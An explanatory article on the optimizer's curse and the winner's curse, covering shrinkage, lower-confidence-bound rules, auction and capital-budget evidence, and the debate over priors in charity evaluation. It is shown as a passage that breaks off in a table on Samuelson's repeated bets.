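# Cautious choice as a correction for overestimated value

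## Why does the option that looks best tend to disappoint?

Cautious choice means favouring options whose value is well established over options that look better but have weaker evidence behind them. A company may choose a modest project it understands over an ambitious one it does not, and a programmer may have an algorithm rank options by a low estimate of their value instead of the central one. One of several arguments for such caution is statistical. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less than the estimate. Caution might correct for that, depending on where the overestimate comes from and what the correction is meant to improve.

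Much of the vocabulary comes from decision analysis, the practice of putting numbers on options before choosing among them. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) use "true value" to mean the expected worth of an option that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A value estimate is the figure that a real, limited analysis gives. In their example, a $50,000 consulting study produces the estimate, while calculating the true value might cost millions.

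### Risky payoffs and poor estimates

A payoff can be uncertain even when everyone knows its expected value. A ticket that pays $200 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, is risky, yet its expected value is $100 and no further study would change that figure. A new shop in an unfamiliar town is probably risky too, but its expected value is also poorly estimated. A consultant may value it at $100,000, and a fuller study might well change that to $60,000 or $140,000.

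Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with known odds and the same expected payoff. A risk-averse person would take $100 in cash, and perhaps even $90, instead of a ticket with an expected payoff of $100. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known odds over options with unknown odds. The standard example, published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, has two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an undisclosed mix of red and black. Someone who prefers to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black is ambiguity averse. Neither attitude is in itself a correction for an error. Someone who takes $90 instead of the ticket, for example, has not overestimated the ticket's value.

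The standard error of a value estimate is the typical gap between the estimate and the true value. For a sample average, it is σ/√n, the standard deviation of single observations divided by the square root of their number. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, traces the formula to the French mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1730. If customers' spending has a standard deviation of $20, surveying 25 customers gives an average with a standard error of $4, and surveying 100 reduces it to $2. Surveying more customers does not shrink an error that comes from a wrong assumption.

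The lower confidence bound (LCB) is the value estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, and the LCB rule is to pick the option with the highest bound. Suppose site A has an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 5, and site B has an estimate of 110 with a standard error of 20. With a multiple of one, the bounds are 95 and 90, so the rule selects A even though B has the higher estimate. With a multiple of one half, the bounds are 97.5 and 100, so the rule selects B.

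Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. If site A is truly worth 98 and site B 105, choosing A carries a regret of 7 and choosing B carries none. Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. It is 2 for A and 5 for B, so in this case the better choice is also the more disappointing one.

### The optimizer's curse

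Smith and Winkler showed that the option with the highest estimated value should turn out, on average, to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (meaning that repeated estimates of the same option would be right on average). They called this the optimizer's curse. An estimate may be the highest because the option is good or because the error happened to be favourable, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

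*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) presents the proof to engineering students in three steps. Here C is the chosen option and B is the truly best option.

1. C has the highest estimate, so the estimate of C is at least the estimate of B.
2. B is the best option, so the true value of B is at least the true value of C. Together with the first step, this means that (estimate of C − true value of C) ≥ (estimate of B − true value of B).
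3. Now average over all the errors that might have occurred. The estimate of B is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The left-hand side, which is the expected disappointment, must therefore average to zero or more.

The third step works for B but not for C because the errors can change which option is C but not which option is B. The argument doesn't require the errors to be bell-shaped or independent, or the estimates to be equally precise. The expected disappointment is strictly positive whenever the errors can change which option looks best.

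The size of the disappointment depends on the options and on the errors in their estimates. Smith and Winkler began with the simplest case, in which all the options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The expected disappointment is then 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If a firm compares ten projects that are each truly worth $1 million, with a standard error of $200,000, the project with the highest estimate will on average appear to be worth about $1.31 million. Each additional option raises the figure by less than the one before.

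Equal options are the worst case for the forecast. When true values lie further apart, the best option wins more often, and its own estimate is unbiased. The 2006 paper contained wrong figures for this situation, because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, gave new ones for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Separation between neighbouring true values (in standard errors) | Expected disappointment (in standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best option |
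|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original table had 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a separation of 1.0. A reader who relied on it would have concluded that the curse fades much faster than it does.

The effect is weaker when the options share errors. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field may all rest on the same guess about the amount of oil in place. If that guess is too high, it raises all the estimates and has little effect on which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler give a simple example in which two options have equal true values, and each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the winning estimate is too high that often. If the two estimates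 always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so there is no disappointment on average, though any single forecast will still be wrong. If the errors always run in opposite directions, the effect is stronger, because one estimate is always too high and that option wins.

The less precise an estimate is, the more likely it is to be far too high. Suppose a large group of options are all worth 100, and half are estimated with a standard error of 5 and half with a standard error of 20. About 2% of the precise estimates will exceed 110, compared with about 31% of the imprecise ones. The highest estimates will therefore belong mostly to the options the analyst knows least about.

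Wainer and his colleague Harris Zwerling found this pattern in the fifth-grade reading scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. A small school's average is noisier because fewer pupils contribute to it. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest (the smallest 3%), about four times as many as expected if size were irrelevant. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest, and across all the schools there was no apparent relation between size and performance at that age. Wainer argues that the foundations that spent heavily on breaking up large American schools had looked only at the top of such a list. The LCB rule would have moved the small schools down the ranking, which is the main statistical attraction of caution, but it would also have moved down any small school that really was excellent.

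### Oil leases and capital budgets

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the idea in 1971, before it had a name, for auctions of drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which the company had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Thaler (1988) sets out their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to have overvalued the tract. The engineers wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill." *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, supported their hypothesis with a formal model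 and showed that it holds well beyond oil leases.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of this winner's curse. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the winner may still make a profit. The milder version has the same structure as the optimizer's curse, with rival bidders in place of rival options. But a decision maker comparing ten projects can see all ten estimates, while a bidder sees only its own and has to work out what winning would imply about the others. Thaler notes that fully rational bidders would allow for this and bid low enough to avoid the curse.

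The winner of an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value, and many bidders do not allow for this. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the best-known experiment, and Thaler gives the figures. MBA students in 48 auctions bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. The students generally guessed too low, but selecting the highest bid more than offset this. In a later series of experiments by Kagel and Levin, small groups of bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction where theory predicted a profit of $4.68, because the subjects bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have bid less.

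The evidence from real auctions is less clear. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. This gap could mean that the winners overvalued the leases, but it does not prove it. One group of economists calculated that buyers of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases issued between 1954 and 1969 lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value. Another group, using a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, found that the buyers made money. But it also estimated that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and that the median firm should have cut its bids by about a third. These findings support the milder version of the curse better than the harsher one.

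Researchers in corporate finance reached the same conclusion without studying auctions. According to Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), Brown noted in 1974 that forecasts for adopted projects will look overoptimistic simply because firms do not adopt the projects with low forecasts. In 1984, Harrison and March studied what they called postdecision surprise, the difference between what a decision maker gets and what the estimate led her to expect. Smith and Winkler adopted the term and argued that their own field had still not absorbed the point.

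### Estimates that are too high before anyone chooses

Besides selection, chosen options may disappoint because staff inflate the figures for projects they want approved, or because planners are optimistic. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies, in which 80% thought that investment proposals overstated future revenue, 37% considered the overstatement intentional, and 36% attributed it to inexperience. It is hard to know how much weight to give these explanations, because an officer who mostly sees the results of approved projects would form the same impression even if every forecast had been honest and unbiased.

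The same ambiguity arises in a dispute about public works. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have shown that roads, railways and similar projects cost more and deliver less, on average, than planners predicted, and they attribute this to deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that selection alone can produce the pattern, as long as the predictions influence which projects go ahead. In examples based on a database of projects, they found that the effect may be substantial. Overruns alone are therefore not evidence of deception, but this does not show that the planners were honest, and both causes may well contribute.

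In principle, a second estimate can help show whether a chosen project looked too good because of selection or because the organisation inflates all its figures. If selection is the only cause, an independent analyst's new estimate will be unbiased and usually lower than the first. If the organisation's methods or incentives inflate its figures, a second estimate made in the same way will also be too high. The results of rejected projects would help too, because selection alone leaves their estimates too low on average, since the errors across all projects cancel out, while general inflation leaves them too high. But organisations rarely build the projects they reject, so this evidence is rare.

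The two causes also combine. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that if some evaluators are more biased than others, the winning option comes out on top partly because of bias and partly because of luck. Hubris among takeover bidders is one example, since the managers most inclined to overrate a target are the most likely to buy it.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the overestimate can be when the estimates come from a statistical model. Analysts often fit a model to past data, use it to decide who should receive which treatment, and then use a model again to estimate the gain from the new assignment. Any such model overestimates some assignments and underestimates others, and an optimisation procedure will tend to pick the overestimated ones. They simulated matching refugees to cities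 in a setting where no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, obtained with similar methods, ranged from 22% to 75%.

Re-estimating an option's value with a second model trained on separate data removes the error due to luck, but the second model can share the first one's systematic errors. Bastani and colleagues found this flawed method in 53 of the 55 papers they sampled from the journal *Management Science*. The real programmes may still have achieved gains. After seeing the critique, one of the original research teams estimated the gains again without relying on a predictive model.

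### Two tests of a correction

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is a fault in the forecast, and not necessarily in the decision. If all the estimates are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice on the information available, even though it will probably disappoint. A proposed correction therefore has to be tested separately on whether it makes the forecast for the chosen option accurate and whether it leads to a better choice, meaning one with lower regret.

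Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that the disappointment with the chosen option equals the amount by which its estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, plus the regret. When Smith and Winkler's three options are equally good, regret is zero and the whole disappointment of 0.85 standard errors is forecasting error. At a separation of 1.0, the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option by about 0.22 standard errors on average, and regret from wrong choices accounts for the other 0.32. (The withdrawn figures of 2006 closely match the first of these components, so the original simulation may have compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one.) Expected regret is largest, at about a third of a standard error, when the separation is around 0.8, because wrong choices lose little value when the options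 are closer and are rare when they are further apart.

Berman and colleagues compared a range of corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. One of them, sample splitting, uses half of the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. Luck in the first half doesn't influence the second, so the forecast for the chosen treatment is unbiased, but the choice rests on only half the evidence. Suppose that one treatment is truly better by 5 units, that individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 20, and that each treatment has 50 participants. Berman and colleagues' formula gives an expected regret of about 0.5 units when choosing on the full data and about 0.9 when choosing on half of it. Bootstrap corrections, which estimate the bias by repeatedly resampling the data, don't change regret because they adjust only the forecast, after the choice has been made.

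No method did best on everything. For an unbiased forecast of the chosen treatment, a refined form of sample splitting did well when the treatments were similar, and no correction was needed when they were far apart. For low regret, choosing the treatment with the highest average was best whenever the treatments differed at all. That last result is partly due to the design, which gave both treatments the same number of participants and so equally precise estimates, and it may not hold when some estimates are much noisier than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy, shrinkage, accounts for differences in precision by moving each estimate towards the average of comparable options, with less precise estimates moved further. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms in simulations that this removes the bias from selected results when the analyst's assumptions about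 that average and the spread around it are correct.

The LCB rule can fail in the opposite way to sample splitting, by picking the better option but undervaluing it. The two sites again have estimates of 100 and 110, with standard errors of 5 and 20, and this time their true values are 98 and 88. Subtracting two standard errors gives bounds of 90 and 70, so the rule picks site A, the better one, with no regret. But anyone who budgets on the bound of 90 undervalues the site by 8, while the uncorrected estimate of 100 is off by only 2.

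## When does marking down uncertain options fix the error?

Shrinkage, the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed, combines a value estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution representing what the decision maker would have expected before she saw the estimate. The prior usually describes how the true values of comparable options are spread. Like the LCB rule, shrinkage marks down attractive options with weak evidence. But the LCB rule uses no prior, so the two rules can lead to opposite choices.

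### How shrinkage works

When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correction needs four numbers: the estimate V, its standard error s, the average true value of comparable options m, and the standard deviation of those true values t. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a corrected value of

m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (V − m)

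The fraction in brackets is the share of the estimate's distance from the average that remains after the correction. It is nine tenths if s is a third of t, one half if they are equal, and one tenth if s is three times t. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) that only the ratio of s to t matters. If one class of projects has estimates twice as noisy as another's and true values twice as spread out, the fraction is the same for both.

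Choosing the option with the highest corrected value removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the standard errors are right. An option's corrected value is the average true value of options with estimates like these. Picking the highest corrected value doesn't bias it, because the pick depends only on estimates that the correction has already used. No other rule based on the same estimates gives a higher expected true value, so this one also has the lowest expected regret.

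The corrected values of individual options are still biased. With m = 8, t = 4 and s = 6, an option truly worth 16 gets a corrected value of about 10.5 on average, and an option truly worth 0 gets about 5.5. These errors cancel out across all the options, but an excellent option with weak evidence usually looks ordinary.

titotal simulated a charity evaluator that compares 30 programmes by the lives they save per million dollars. The true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100. When every estimate had a standard error of 50, the highest one was typically too high by about 50 lives, or 25%. The formula multiplies each estimate by 0.8 in this case, which removed the bias and left the ranking as it was.

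In a second version, half of the programmes were speculative, with a standard error of 200. The highest raw estimate then belonged to a speculative programme 93% of the time, and an evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest raw estimate. Shrinkage, which multiplied the speculative estimates by 0.2, did better than either approach. It picked the better of the best-looking speculative programme and the best-looking grounded one about 75% of the time, compared with about 30% for the raw estimates. These results depend on titotal's assumption that speculative programmes are as good on average as the others, and no more varied.

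### Two options under both rules

Suppose option A has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 1, and option B has an estimated value of 12 with a standard error of 6. Suppose also that the true values of comparable options have a standard deviation of 4. After correction, A's estimate keeps 16/17 of its distance from the average, or about 94%, and B's keeps 16/52, or about 31%.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
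|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected estimate | 10.00 | 12.00 | B |
| Shrinkage with m = 8 | 9.88 | 9.23 | A |
| Shrinkage with m = 12 | 10.12 | 12.00 | B |
| LCB with k = 0.25 | 9.75 | 10.50 | B |
| LCB with k = 1 | 9.00 | 6.00 | A |

If comparable options average 8, B's estimate of 12 is probably high by luck, and A is the better choice. If they average 12, there is no reason to think B's estimate is too high, and A is a well-measured option of below-average quality. For an average of m, the corrected value of A is 9.41 + 0.06m and that of B is 3.69 + 0.69m, so the choice changes from A to B when m passes about 9.0. The choice also depends on the spread of the options, t. With m = 8, B has the higher corrected value once t exceeds about 5.8, because an option worth 12 is then less unusual.

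The LCB rule compares 10 − k with 12 − 6k, so it chooses A for any k above 0.4, regardless of what comparable options are worth. Choosing A over B gains 0.65 on average if comparable options average 8, but loses 1.88 if they average 12.

Shrinkage with the wrong prior can lead to the same losses. Someone who uses a prior mean of m = 12 when the right figure is 8 will choose B, expect 12 and get 9.23 on average. The error in the corrected value equals the error in m times the share of the estimate that the formula discards. Here that changes B's corrected value by 2.77 but A's by only 0.24, so a wrong prior mean causes the largest errors for options with the weakest evidence.

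No single value of k makes the two rules equivalent, because the deduction under shrinkage depends on how far the estimate lies above the average, while the LCB deduction depends only on the standard error. In titotal's simulation, a speculative programme needs four times the estimate of a grounded one to rank equally after shrinkage. It needs an estimate of 400 lives to match a grounded estimate of 100, and the LCB rule sets the same threshold if k is 2. To match a grounded estimate of 200 it needs 800, which corresponds to a k of 4.

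### Which biases does a penalty correct?

When all options have the same standard error and the same prior, neither shrinkage nor the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule changes the ranking. Shrinkage moves every estimate towards the average by the same proportion, and the LCB rule subtracts the same amount, k standard errors, from each. Both rules change only the forecast, and the LCB forecast is right only if k matches the expected disappointment. That disappointment grows with the number of options, so the right k does too, while the shrinkage formula stays the same.

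Marking down uncertain options changes which one is chosen only if the estimates differ enough in reliability. A contributor to *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, an online discussion, makes this point and cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. As that title indicates, a very high result may itself be a sign of poor measurement, so an analyst who doesn't know the standard errors may be right to rank an extreme estimate below a merely good one.

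A penalty on uncertainty doesn't correct a bias that is the same for every option. Suppose the estimates of A and B are both 3 too high because they rely on the same inflated price forecast. Subtracting 3 from each corrects them to 7 and 9. The LCB rule with k = 1 instead subtracts 1 from A and 6 from B, which leaves A too high and B too low. Shrinkage doesn't remove a shared bias by itself either. If the analyst calculates m by averaging the inflated estimates, the corrected values will still be inflated by the full 3.

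The LCB rule is exactly right when each option's bias is the same multiple of its standard error. This can happen when someone has already selected the options. Suppose each division of a company evaluates five equally good proposals and sends only the one with the highest estimate to head office. According to the table that Ben-Haim reproduces from Smith and Winkler, the submitted estimate will be too high by 1.16 standard errors on average. Subtracting 1.16 standard errors removes the bias, whether a division's standard error is 2 or 10. If head office then picks the highest of the corrected estimates, that choice creates a second optimizer's curse, which the deduction doesn't correct.

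Shrinkage also raises estimates that lie below the average, which a penalty never does. In the example with m = 12, A's value rises from 10 to 10.12. *Decision System Engineering* notes that if an employer interprets test scores in a Bayesian way, less reliable scores for one group don't by themselves lower that group's average wage, because shrinkage raises the low scores as it lowers the high ones. An employer who set wages by a lower confidence bound would pay the group less on average, even if its members were just as productive. But an employer who accepts everyone above a fixed raw score will hire too many people from the group with the noisier scores, and shrinkage reverses this.

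A decision maker who shrinks estimates may look too cautious to outsiders. Rasmusen (1992) argues that managers may refuse projects that seem clearly profitable because they know that an unusually high estimate is probably too high. Suppose that proposed projects lose 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the estimates have a standard error of 10. A project then needs an estimated profit of more than 10 to be worth adopting. If proposed projects instead earned 10 on average, a project with an estimated loss of 9 would be worth adopting. The apparent caution comes from a prior belief that most proposals are bad, so it is justified only to the extent that this belief is accurate.

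### Risk aversion corrects a different problem

Risk aversion also leads people to mark down uncertain options, even when there is no estimation error to correct. For example, the coin-toss ticket's expected value of $100 has a standard error of zero, so shrinkage leaves it unchanged, but a risk-averse buyer will still pay less than $100.

Conversely, someone who is not risk-averse still has a reason to discount uncertain estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in a 2011 post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. In the discussion below the post, he quoted Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities. Crouch had written that symmetrical uncertainty, meaning an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, counts against a programme only for a risk-averse donor. Karnofsky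 considered this inconsistent with a Bayesian adjustment, and the example of A and B supports him. If comparable options average 8, a donor who cares only about the expected result should prefer A, although B's estimate is unbiased.

Toby Ord, also of Giving What We Can, replied that Karnofsky's argument counts against using raw estimates as if they were expected values, not against maximising expected value. This seems right, and it suggests that the decision maker should first correct the estimates, then apply whatever aversion to risk she has to the uncertainty that remains. With t = 4, shrinkage reduces the standard deviation for B's true value from 6 to about 3.3, compared with about 1.0 for A, so a risk-averse person may still prefer A when the corrected values are close. If she lowers B's estimate to allow for error and then applies an uncertainty penalty for the same purpose, she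 counts the error twice.

### The dispute over priors

Ben-Haim, who recommends a worst-case method that uses no probability distributions, describes Smith and Winkler's remedy and then asks his students where its distributions are supposed to come from. That question is hardest to answer for decisions with no obvious group of comparable options, and much of the debate about it has concerned charity.

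Karnofsky begins his case for sceptical priors with restaurant ratings. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. BeerAdvocate builds this judgment into its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score (3.66 at the time). Under that formula, three five-star reviews give a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

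The shrinkage formula determines the right number of imaginary reviews, although Karnofsky writes that BeerAdvocate gave no justification for choosing ten and that it is unclear what one would look like. That number is the variance of individual reviews of the same beer divided by the variance of true quality between beers. Ten is correct if the first variance is ten times the second, and a site with millions of reviews can estimate both. Karnofsky recalls that when BeerAdvocate lowered the number, lesser-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

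Charities are harder, because it isn't clear which average to use. The comparison group for a deworming charity could be other deworming charities, health charities, or all charities, and Karnofsky had no reliable figures for any of them. He still thought it was a mistake to ignore the prior, and that people who multiplied a rough estimate by 10% or 20% to be conservative often discounted it far too little. His extreme example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, without evidence, to do some enormous harm if refused. Suppose the value of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with a standard error of X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so bigger claims deserve less weight. Under the LCB rule with k = 0.5,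 the same claims would be worth 0.5, 5 and 50.

Ord objected that this result depends on the shape of the prior. He thought a normal distribution was wrong for such cases because it makes extreme values almost impossible. If a few options are thousands of times better than average, an extreme estimate is more likely to be true, so the correction should be smaller. The same applies to the more ordinary claim that some health programmes are far better than others.

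David Barry, another reader, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread in cost-effectiveness. He took a published estimate that a type of deworming programme saves a life for $100, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5% of its field. If the middle 95% of charities in the field differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, it would take about $4,500. Barry attributed the narrower range to Giving What We Can and the wider one to GiveWell, although neither had endorsed his numbers.

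Karnofsky's prior was sceptical partly because GiveWell tended to find more unwarranted optimism the further it looked into a cost-effectiveness estimate. Selection alone would produce this pattern if GiveWell looked hardest at the highest estimates, so the pattern is weaker evidence about charities in general than it may seem. Karnofsky concluded that a formal correction was rarely practical, and that informed intuition would often do better than a formula that left out most of what the evaluator knew. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, agreed that the formula was more useful for showing why raw estimates mislead than for calculating new ones.

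Luke Muehlhauser was more confident, calling the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, who had led the work on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published by Coverage Critic in 2019. A "wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for an apparently simple solution that causes more trouble than the hard problem it addresses, because it requires something people don't usually have. Here, that is a well-founded prior. Christian Smith accepted that the Bayesian remedy may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the results of the same projects. But nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most philanthropic programmes, and some causes are too new to have a record.

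He also rejected two substitutes for data. The first is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. This works well enough for someone who knows that a friend is at a café one block away but doesn't know in which direction. It works badly for someone who could ask an expert but instead guesses whether three times the tested dose of a vitamin will do more or less than three times as much good. The second substitute is Karnofsky's intuition. Christian Smith pointed out that anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, even a poorly justified one. If Karnofsky could rarely do the calculation, perhaps his intuitions were not a prior at all, and his method was ordinary critical thinking described in mathematical terms.

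This objection is strong against precise corrected figures for novel causes but weaker against using priors to check a decision. To choose between A and B, someone only has to judge whether comparable options average more or less than about 9, and if she is confident that they average 5 or 6, she doesn't need an exact figure. The LCB rule doesn't avoid the problem, because for A and B, choosing k = 1 has the same effect as assuming that m is below 9, and a user may not realise that she has assumed this. When there is no basis for judging whether m is above or below 9, neither rule settles the choice, and Christian Smith's advice to learn more and to see whether an option looks good under several different models is more useful.

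### Estimating the prior from data

Analysts can often estimate a prior from the options themselves. The spread of the estimates reflects both real differences and noise, so subtracting the variance due to noise from the total variance leaves an estimate of t². Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he and two colleagues, working on a related problem independently of Smith and Winkler, also proposed a method of this kind.

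A reader of Muehlhauser's post gave a small example of this calculation. Ten boxes contain gold coins. One is labelled 50, which is exact. The others are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so each noisy label should keep only 7% of its distance from the average. The estimate for the box marked 60 falls to about 49.4, which makes the exact box the best choice. The nine noisy boxes in fact all held 45 coins. But if the estimate of t, the standard deviation of the real differences, had been 3.1 instead of 2.2, the box marked 60 would have come out ahead, and nine labels are too few to tell these two figures apart.

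With only two options, shrinkage can leave the analyst with no basis for choosing. Berman and colleagues' formula for estimating t² from two treatments gives zero for A and B, because the difference of 2 between the estimates is so small compared with the noise that all of it could be luck. Both options then shrink to 11. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest. In their simulations of experiments on a commercial website-testing platform, with up to ten treatments each, shrinkage gave the smallest average squared error in the forecast, although another method had less bias for the chosen treatment.

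More data makes the estimate steadier, but the correction can still be large. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts given to language models, estimated that the changes it tested improved results by 1.02 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.88. The average standard error was 3.05. At that standard error, the formula keeps about 28% of a measured gain's distance from the average, so a measured gain of 5 points becomes about 2.1.

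Even a large dataset can mislead if true value and precision are related. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) argues that the usual methods assume they are unrelated, and that the data often contradict this. Suppose half of a group of options have estimates as precise as A's and are worth 5 on average, while the other half have estimates as imprecise as B's and are worth 11 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 within each half. An analyst who pools them will find a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. The corrected values are then 9.92 for A and 9.64 for B, so she chooses A. Shrinking each option towards the average of its own half gives 9.71 for A and 11.31 for B, which makes B clearly better. The standard correction therefore leads her to the wrong choice, which she would have avoided by using the raw estimates. The LCB rule would also lead her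 to choose A for any k above 0.4.

The paper's remedy is to let the prior depend on the standard error. In tests on measures of economic mobility for American neighbourhoods, this consistently selected neighbourhoods with higher mobility than standard shrinkage did. The improvement was often as large as the gain from using standard shrinkage instead of none, and sometimes several times as large. Bayesian hybrid shrinkage, which Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed for experiments at Meta, addresses a similar weakness by adjusting the amount of shrinkage to each experiment's characteristics.

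A company with good records can compare past forecasts with results. If earlier projects with forecasts of around 12 delivered 9 on average, then 9 is a reasonable estimate for a new project with the same forecast and similarly good evidence, and the company doesn't need to specify a prior. These records normally cover only adopted projects, which does little harm if managers approved projects on the forecast alone. But if they approved some because of favourable information that the forecast left out, the past results will overstate what a new project is likely to deliver.

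GiveWell doesn't make an explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. According to titotal, it instead scrutinises its candidates closely and applies specific discounts, such as multiplying the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because they rest largely on a single experiment. titotal doubts that this is enough, because GiveWell appears to assess each programme separately without allowing for its own selection among them. But a full correction on top of the existing discount would penalise the same weakness twice. titotal also notes that a formula designed for independent errors will correct too much if the programmes share errors. GiveWell's Top Charities Fund avoids most of these difficulties by supporting only programmes with a large body of evidence from randomised trials. The estimates for these programmes are more precise, and their precision is probably more similar, so a correction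 would change the ranking less.

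## Do cautious people and firms offset their own optimism?

Shrinkage is a deliberate correction, but people and firms are often cautious for other reasons, and this caution may offset their optimism unintentionally. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to be both too optimistic and too cautious because they treat each problem as unique. Their forecasts are too optimistic because they take an "inside view", imagining how the plan will unfold and neglecting how similar plans have turned out. They are too cautious because they judge each gamble alone, ignoring that gains and losses partly cancel out over many gambles.

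*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* says that the balance between excessive caution and excessive optimism affects how much risk a person or organisation takes. The two errors would cancel only if they were the same size in every decision, and there is little reason to expect that.

Suppose a manager gives a possible loss twice the weight of an equal gain. This caution cancels her optimism exactly if she also doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Suppose she instead forecasts routine projects accurately but overestimates the odds of novel ones by a factor of four:

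| Project | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | True chance of success | Chance she believes | True expected value | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 100 | 60% | 60% | +20 | Reject |
| Novel | 300 | 100 | 20% | 50% | −20 | Accept |

Her optimism and her caution offset each other on average across the two projects, but she makes the wrong choice on both. If she corrected only one of the errors, she would still get one project wrong. She would accept both projects if she only stopped overweighting losses, and reject both if she only corrected her forecasts.

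Optimism probably does vary in this way. *The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy* (Gervais, Heaton and Odean, 2002) reviews studies of how well people judge the accuracy of their own beliefs. Meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who make similar judgments repeatedly and soon learn the results, tend to do well. Most people are overconfident about difficult questions. Large investments are infrequent and difficult to forecast, and their results arrive late and are hard to interpret, so experience is unlikely to make a manager's optimism match her caution.

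### Repeated gambles

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a coin toss that would either win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague declined, but said he would accept 100 such bets. One bet has an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $150. For n independent bets, the expected gain is $50 × n but the standard deviation is only $150 × √n, so risk falls relative to the expected gain:

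| Number of bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ expected gain | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 3.0 | 50% |
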